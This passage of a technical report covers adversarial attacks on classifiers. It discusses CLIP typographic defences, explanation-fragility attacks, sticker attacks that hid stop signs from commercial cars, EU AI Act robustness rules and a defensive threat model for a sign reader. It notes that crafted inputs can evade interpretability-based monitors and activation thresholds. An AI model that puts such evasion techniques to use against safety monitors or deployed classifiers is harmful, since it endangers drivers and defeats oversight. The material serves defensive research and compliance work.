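| Liu and colleagues, Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, text score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The last four columns give results for sets of images with misleading text. The new method does best on most of these sets, though Hufe and colleagues reported 72.2% for Dyslexify on PAINT when they used more data. On the largest model, one version of the new method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 points, which the averages don't show. Liu and colleagues reduced this drop to 0.4 points by switching off a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on images without text.

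Both groups measured accuracy on fixed sets of images, so the results don't show how the defences would fare against an attacker who adapts to them. Hufe and colleagues call such a test infeasible because written text isn't differentiable, so there is no gradient to follow. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions against the defended model, much as TextFooler finds words by trial and error. Square Attack doesn't need a gradient either. Hufe and colleagues' defence protects only the class token. Many systems that combine CLIP with a language model also use the vectors for individual patches, which may still carry the text.

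García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used interpretability both before and after generating adversarial inputs for a language model. They studied how GPT-2 Small, the model in which Elimadi later compared circuits, completes three-letter acronyms. They first found the components responsible for the task, then generated adversarial inputs, and finally used those inputs to locate the components behind the vulnerable predictions. The study shows that the approach can work inside a language model, but the task is next-token prediction, so it doesn't test the approach on a text classifier.

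### Attacks on the explanation

An attacker can also target the explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, looked for small perturbations that change an image's heat map while its label stays the same. If I(x) is the heat map and D measures the difference between two maps, the attack tries to

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to f(x + δ) = f(x) and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

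They found that two images which look the same to a person and get the same label can have very different heat maps.

A simple function shows how this can happen with maps based on the gradient. Suppose a score depends on one pixel value as x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The second term adds or subtracts at most 0.01, but the slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which varies between −9 and 11. Changing x by about 0.003, less than one brightness level, can take the slope from one extreme to the other. The gradient is correct at each point, but it poorly predicts how the score responds to any larger change.

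Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Aaron Li and colleagues (2025) found that, in most of the situations they tested, tiny changes to a language model's input altered which autoencoder features were active but had little effect on the model's output.

These results matter most when someone uses an explanation to judge a single input that an attacker may have altered. A doctor shouldn't treat a heat map as proof that a network used the lesion, and a monitor that checks for suspicious features may miss an input designed to avoid activating them. The version of Liu and colleagues' defence that switches off a head only when its output is unusually strong may have the same problem, if an attacker can find text that changes the label but keeps the head's output below the threshold.

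Misleading interpretability results are less of a problem when predicting mistakes, because researchers can choose the images they study and test each prediction on the classifier itself. If adding a baseball to a picture of a whale makes the network label it a shark, the mistake is real even if the atlas was misleading about its cause. A search that finds no mistakes is much weaker evidence, because most of the attribution tools in the 2023 benchmark struggled even with flaws that were visible in the image.

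## Road-sign recognition and EU law: what developers of deployed classifiers need to know

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fed an altered image or text straight into a network. In a product, the network is part of a larger system. A car that reads road signs has a camera that captures each sign from changing distances and angles, software that finds the sign in the picture, and rules for when to show the result to the driver. An attack has to work despite all of these, and the developer has to decide which attacks to prepare for.

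### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether adversarial examples still work on real objects. They put graffiti-like black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier read it as a different sign. The classifier gave the intended wrong label for every photograph taken in the lab and for 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

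The setting favoured the attackers. They had built the classifier and could read its weights. It also received pictures already cropped to the sign, so the stickers didn't have to work on a system that must first find the sign. Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs had consistently fooled one commercial car system, even though the researchers had no access to its internals. Neither study could show how many other cars would make the same mistake.

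### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. All four came from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, but the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to say which car produced which result. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both.

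The researchers tried three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the software. They designed the stickers using two public sign detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, driving past the sign three times for each.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
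|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack with the best published transfer rate never worked, though ten combinations are too few to rank the three attacks. The failures probably weren't caused by poor reimplementation, since the researchers' versions matched or beat the originals on the models the attacks were designed for.

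The low average understates the risk for the one car that reads both stop signs and speed limits. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from that car, and both worked on all three drives. No attack hid a speed limit from it.

With three drives, any single result could also be due to chance. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail on all three drives about one time in 16. The cars drove at 5 mph, in sunshine, from about 50 metres away, so each had about 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with less than five at 25 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

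### Cars that remember a sign

The researchers think a design feature they call spatial memorization explains part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds.

This memory makes a sign harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose the car gets n separate looks at a sign, and stickers hide it from any one look with probability p. They have to work every time, which happens with probability

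pⁿ

A fake sign has to fool the car only once. If it does so on any one look with probability q, it succeeds overall with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a car looks at a sign ten times and each look is independent, stickers that work 90% of the time hide the sign from all ten looks on only 35% of drives, while a fake sign that works 10% of the time is detected at least once on 65% of drives. Successive video frames resemble each other, so the true figures would be less extreme. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for the system's memory of detected signs, some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

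However, memory can't be the whole explanation. The car without memory resisted all six combinations tried on it, and the car that was fooled by two attacks does have memory. Differences between the cars' networks or training data may matter more, but the researchers couldn't inspect either. They also didn't test fake signs on the cars, although memory should help an attacker most with that kind of attack.

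### General models used as classifiers

A developer can also classify images with a general multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, instead of a specialised network. These models have their own weaknesses. Talluri cites a study by Wu and colleagues that found systematic vulnerabilities in how multimodal agents connect instructions to image content, and CLIP made mistakes with written labels because it could read them. Neither finding gives a failure rate for road signs. The low success rates on the four cars don't apply to general models either, because they depend on each car's detector and memory. A developer who uses a general model should therefore measure its errors on altered versions of the images the product will handle, using the product's camera and prompt.

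### Tiny changes or a knocked-over sign

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most research on defences wrongly assumes an attacker who must keep changes imperceptible. They looked for a real product whose attackers would face that limit and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Both methods work from every angle and require no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker.

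*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST report cited earlier (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes real cases that fit this argument. In the second half of 2020, people made more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face recognition service ID.me by wearing masks, using deepfakes or holding up pictures of someone else. They wanted to claim unemployment benefits and had no reason to limit how many pixels they changed.

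Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker can submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this easier. By the RobustBench figures given earlier, an attacker would need about 19 CIFAR-10 images on average to find a mistake by the undefended network, but only about eight for the adversarially trained network of 2017. Protection against small changes also did not extend to larger ones. An adversarially trained MNIST network that nobody had broken within its perturbation limit fell to 0% accuracy when the attack could change the background freely. A line drawn at random across the digit fooled it after a median of six tries.

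Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it. In his view, the share of all possible inputs that a model gets wrong usually matters less than whether its mistakes are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. FGSM finds such mistakes in one step. He also defended the study of small perturbations as basic research that may later help with practical security. He and his co-authors had intended these perturbations as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder ones.

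Goodfellow proposed choosing between models by how often the developer expects an attacker. Let A₀ and R₀ be the clean and robust accuracy of an ordinary model, and A₁ and R₁ those of a robust one. If a share s of the inputs comes from attackers who stay within the budget, and all errors cost the same, the robust model makes fewer mistakes when

s > (A₀ − A₁) / [(A₀ − A₁) + (R₁ − R₀)]

This threshold is about 15% for the 2017 CIFAR-10 network and about 1.5% for the best network of 2024, which loses much less clean accuracy. The objection about accuracy is therefore weaker than it was in 2018, at least for small images. The lower threshold does not affect the objection about unrealistic attackers, because the formula counts only attacks within the budget.

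The evidence suggests that small perturbations are more useful for diagnosing a network than for defining everything to defend against. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers with a modified version of the kind of optimisation used to find small perturbations, so the weakness wasn't confined to invisible noise. But the earlier results for corrupted tissue slides and foggy photographs showed that adversarial training helps with some other changes and not with others, so developers have to test the changes that matter for their product.

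### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), names adversarial examples in one of its rules for "high-risk" systems. Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. "Where appropriate", developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use inputs designed to cause a mistake.

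Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no perturbation budget and no minimum robust accuracy. Measures must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", so developers largely choose the threat model themselves. The article treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity issue. In Article 15(4), robustness means resilience to errors and faults, which developers may achieve with backups and fail-safe plans. Researchers use "robustness" for resilience to both attacks and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses this difference in terminology and the difficulties it may cause for compliance.

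The rules don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The new date depends on the kind of product:

| Kind of high-risk system | Does Article 15(5) apply directly? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as some biometric systems | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
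| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as some medical devices | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Products under Annex I, Section B, which includes motor vehicles | No | When vehicle law adopts matching rules |

A developer of a skin-lesion classifier may have to comply with Article 15(5) directly, while a developer of a car's sign reader will meet its requirements through vehicle legislation. The European Union expects such sector laws to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but gives no date.

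A sign reader might also fall outside the high-risk category. Under the 2026 regulation, a system meant only to assist the user has no safety function. But a component whose failure endangers people counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. A reader that only displays the speed limit therefore has a better case for exemption than one that slows the car.

Systems that Article 15 does cover are generally exempt if they were on the market before the relevant date, until their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

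### Unfinished standards and imperfect defences

Harmonised standards are meant to turn these general duties into specific tests. A developer who follows one is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers, but only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*.

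The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It has sections on model evasion, how much knowledge testers should assume an attacker has, and acceptance criteria. The public enquiry ran until 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN. According to the draft, it may still change and isn't yet a European Standard. A separate standard on accuracy and robustness is also in draft, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

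Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the quality-management standard EN 18286 as published and the risk-management standard as still in development. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if its enquiry is positive. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will address the enquiry's comments in the next version. The first edition may therefore contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

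Even a finished standard can't supply a defence that researchers don't have. Vassilev and colleagues find that three classes of defence have held up:

- Adversarial training, with the costs described earlier.
- Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. It can certify some inputs against L2 changes up to a certain size.
- Formal verification, which proves a similar guarantee from the network's own calculations, but scales poorly to large networks.

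They conclude that building models that resist evasion while staying accurate "remains an open problem". Adding a detector for adversarial examples is not an easy solution, since researchers have bypassed ten such detectors, and later work suggests that detecting attacks is as hard as resisting them. The proofs also cover only changes within a stated limit, which a large sticker would normally exceed. NIST's voluntary guidance describes what developers can expect of a defence but doesn't require them to use one.

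### A threat model for a sign reader

Suppose a company is building a camera system that reads stop signs and speed limits, shows them to the driver and can slow the car. The attacker can buy the same car, practise on it and alter signs on a public road, but can't reach the camera or its software. Invisible pixel changes are a low priority, because the camera would lose most of them. The company plans for any change that leaves the sign readable to a driver, and also for false and missing signs:

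| Problem | Test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | Published attacks, ordinary graffiti, dirt and stickers | Use the sign recorded on a digital map and warn the driver |
| False sign | Printed signs, and signs on lorries and T-shirts | Compare with the map and don't brake hard because of the sign alone |
| Missing or fallen sign | Remove the sign | Use the map and warn the driver |

The company has access to its own network, so it can also use a search like SNAFUE to find everyday objects that confuse the network, and print pictures of them as stickers. The company should use more than one kind of test. When Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of change, average and worst-case robustness differed by 23.5 percentage points.

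Each test should measure what the car does over a whole approach to the sign, at normal speed on a closed track, not just the share of video frames the network gets right. The number of drives also matters. If an attack fails on 59 independent drives in a row, the company can be 95% confident that the attack works less than 5% of the time under those conditions. With three failures in a row, the company could only rule out success rates above about 63% at the same confidence level.

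The company also has to decide how many detections the car needs before it remembers a sign. With the earlier figures of ten looks, a 90% chance of hiding a real sign from each look and a 10% chance that a fake one registers, the choice looks like this:

| Detections needed | Stickers hide a real sign | Car accepts a fake sign |
|---|---|---|
| One | 35% | 65% |
| Two | 74% | 26% |

The best setting depends on the sign. Missing a stop sign can cause a collision at a junction, so the company might require one detection for stop signs but two for speed limits. The map can then catch some of the false stop signs that the lower threshold lets through.

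The map is useful because stickers on a sign can't alter it, but it may be out of date, and it won't show a temporary limit at roadworks. If the camera reads a lower limit than the map, the car could slow gently and ask the driver to check. If the camera reads a higher limit, the car could keep to the map's limit until the driver confirms the change. This delays the driver slightly when the map is wrong, but an attacker who alters only the sign can't make the car speed up without the driver's confirmation.
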